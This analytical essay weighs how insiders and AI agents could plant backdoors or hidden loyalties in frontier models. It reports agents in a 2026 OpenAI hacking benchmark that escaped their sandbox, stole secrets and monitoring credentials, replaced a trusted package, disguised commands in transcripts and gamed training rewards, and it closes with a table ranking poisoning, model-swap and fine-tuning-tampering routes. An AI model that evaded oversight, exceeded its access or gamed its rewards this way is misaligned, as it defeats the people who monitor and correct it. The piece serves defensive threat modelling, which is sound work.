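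ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said the sabotage had not affected its commercial models and that online claims about the losses were greatly exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The case is not evidence that a junior insider could give a model a hidden behaviour, because that behaviour would have to survive further training and testing.

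Two incidents at xAI in 2025 were closer to a swap, but they involved the system prompt instead of the weights. In February, users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its review of changes and have staff monitor the system around the clock.

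Davidson's Plans A and B both require a developer to prevent unauthorised changes to the prompt, so xAI met neither standard at the time. That doesn't establish how well it protected Grok's weights, because a prompt is a short text that staff change often, while a weight file is enormous and changes only with a new version. Users noticed both prompt changes because the effects were obvious. An insider who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would try to avoid such effects.

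### AI agents as insiders

Misbehaviour by AI agents is documented in much more detail. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Many agents that received one of those 198 looked for a way to cheat.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. Its investigation did not cover the agents' later breach of OpenAI's systems, so the public account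 of that comes from OpenAI.

On 9 July, an agent began an attack that replaced a trusted software package in an internal store with a version it controlled under the same name. Any OpenAI system that fetched the package would have run the agent's version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The attack closely resembled a model swap, except that the file contained software for a benchmark task instead of model weights.

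Ten days later, agents exploited a known Linux flaw to take control of the machine hosting their test environment, and gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's servers. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. In one evaluation that was still running, an agent replaced the control session and network connections with its own. In a separate test that day, agents running another internal model used a signing key left behind by earlier agents to give themselves administrator rights.

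OpenAI reports no changes to any model's weights or training data during these events, but doesn't rule them out. The stolen key signed access tokens, not weights. OpenAI later locked down the weights of the research models involved, but it did so to contain the models after they misbehaved, so the lockdown is not a sign that someone had altered the files.

The agents did acquire several things that would help with a swap, including administrator access, a signing key and credentials for a monitoring tool. The July events are strong evidence that some models now have the hacking skill needed to corrupt their successors. Banerjee and Aarne had doubted that models were capable enough to do this. The events are not evidence that any model has the goal of shaping its successors, since these agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI had also turned off some of its usual safeguards. In a later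 experiment, adding the standard instructions and software from its products made the models more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure.

Agents that can falsify records would also weaken the defences that depend on logs. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The disguises were all small in scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two may be describing different records, but a developer shouldn't let an agent write the only record of its own actions.

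People also have to act on the warnings they receive. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board in May. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. An alert about a mismatched weight file would be just as useless if its recipient let the server start anyway.

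An agent can influence a model without breaking into anything. OpenAI found that agents had cheated during earlier training runs and received rewards for it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a flaw in the setup and copied the program instead. The training algorithm rewarded this and adjusted the weights to make similar behaviour more likely. During one of the training runs for the main model in the Hugging Face attack, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment.

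OpenAI doesn't suggest that those agents were trying to change the model's future behaviour, but a misaligned agent that understood its training could use the same process to do so.

Agents may soon have even more direct control over training. LifeArchitect.ai's *The Memo* relays a report from OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained another model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A human insider doing that job would have every opportunity to tamper with the fine-tuning. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, although the version used there had reduced safeguards. This is not evidence that Sol tampered with Luna.

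### How the ranking changes with the attacker and the goal

The table gives the most promising route for each kind of attacker against a frontier developer, judging by the experiments and incidents so far.

| Attacker | Narrow backdoor | Broad loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider without access | Poisoned web text | No demonstrated route |
| Contractor | Poisoned post-training examples | Probably out of reach |
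| Intruder with stolen credentials | Model swap if nobody checks the weights, otherwise poisoned data | Model swap if nobody checks the weights, otherwise fine-tuning tampering |
| Employee | Poisoned post-training examples | Fine-tuning tampering or a model swap |
| AI agent doing research | Poisoned data or rewards | Fine-tuning tampering with a successor model |

Web poisoning is the most important route for outsiders because they have no real alternative, although it does not work especially well. The agent backdoor that survived a full training pipeline needed hundreds of thousands of documents, and its fixed command was much simpler than a loyalty. Even so, many people could attempt this attack at little personal risk, and a success could affect several developers at once.

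An employee who wants a narrow backdoor may need only 50 to 100 examples, and adding them can look like ordinary work. Instilling a broad loyalty would probably require controlling a training run and testing the results, which would leave more evidence. An executive could approve the run and discourage questions about it. The choice of route also depends on the employee's job, since someone who maintains the reward code can tamper with a run more easily than someone who only collects data.

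Direct weight editing isn't an attacker's best choice in any row of the table. It could become more attractive if AI systems learn to edit large models reliably, because an intruder could then make a small change on site without training or moving a replacement model.

For a developer that doesn't verify the weights on its servers, model swaps should be the most urgent concern, because one successful swap can affect every user and the developer already knows how to prevent it. Once it has done so, the most serious threat is insiders corrupting post-training, either by poisoning the data or by tampering with the run. The resulting weights carry a valid signature, there may be little or no later training to remove the hidden behaviour, and current audits often miss it. As AI agents take over more post-training work, the developer has to treat their data, rewards and code changes with at least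 as much suspicion as it would an employee's.
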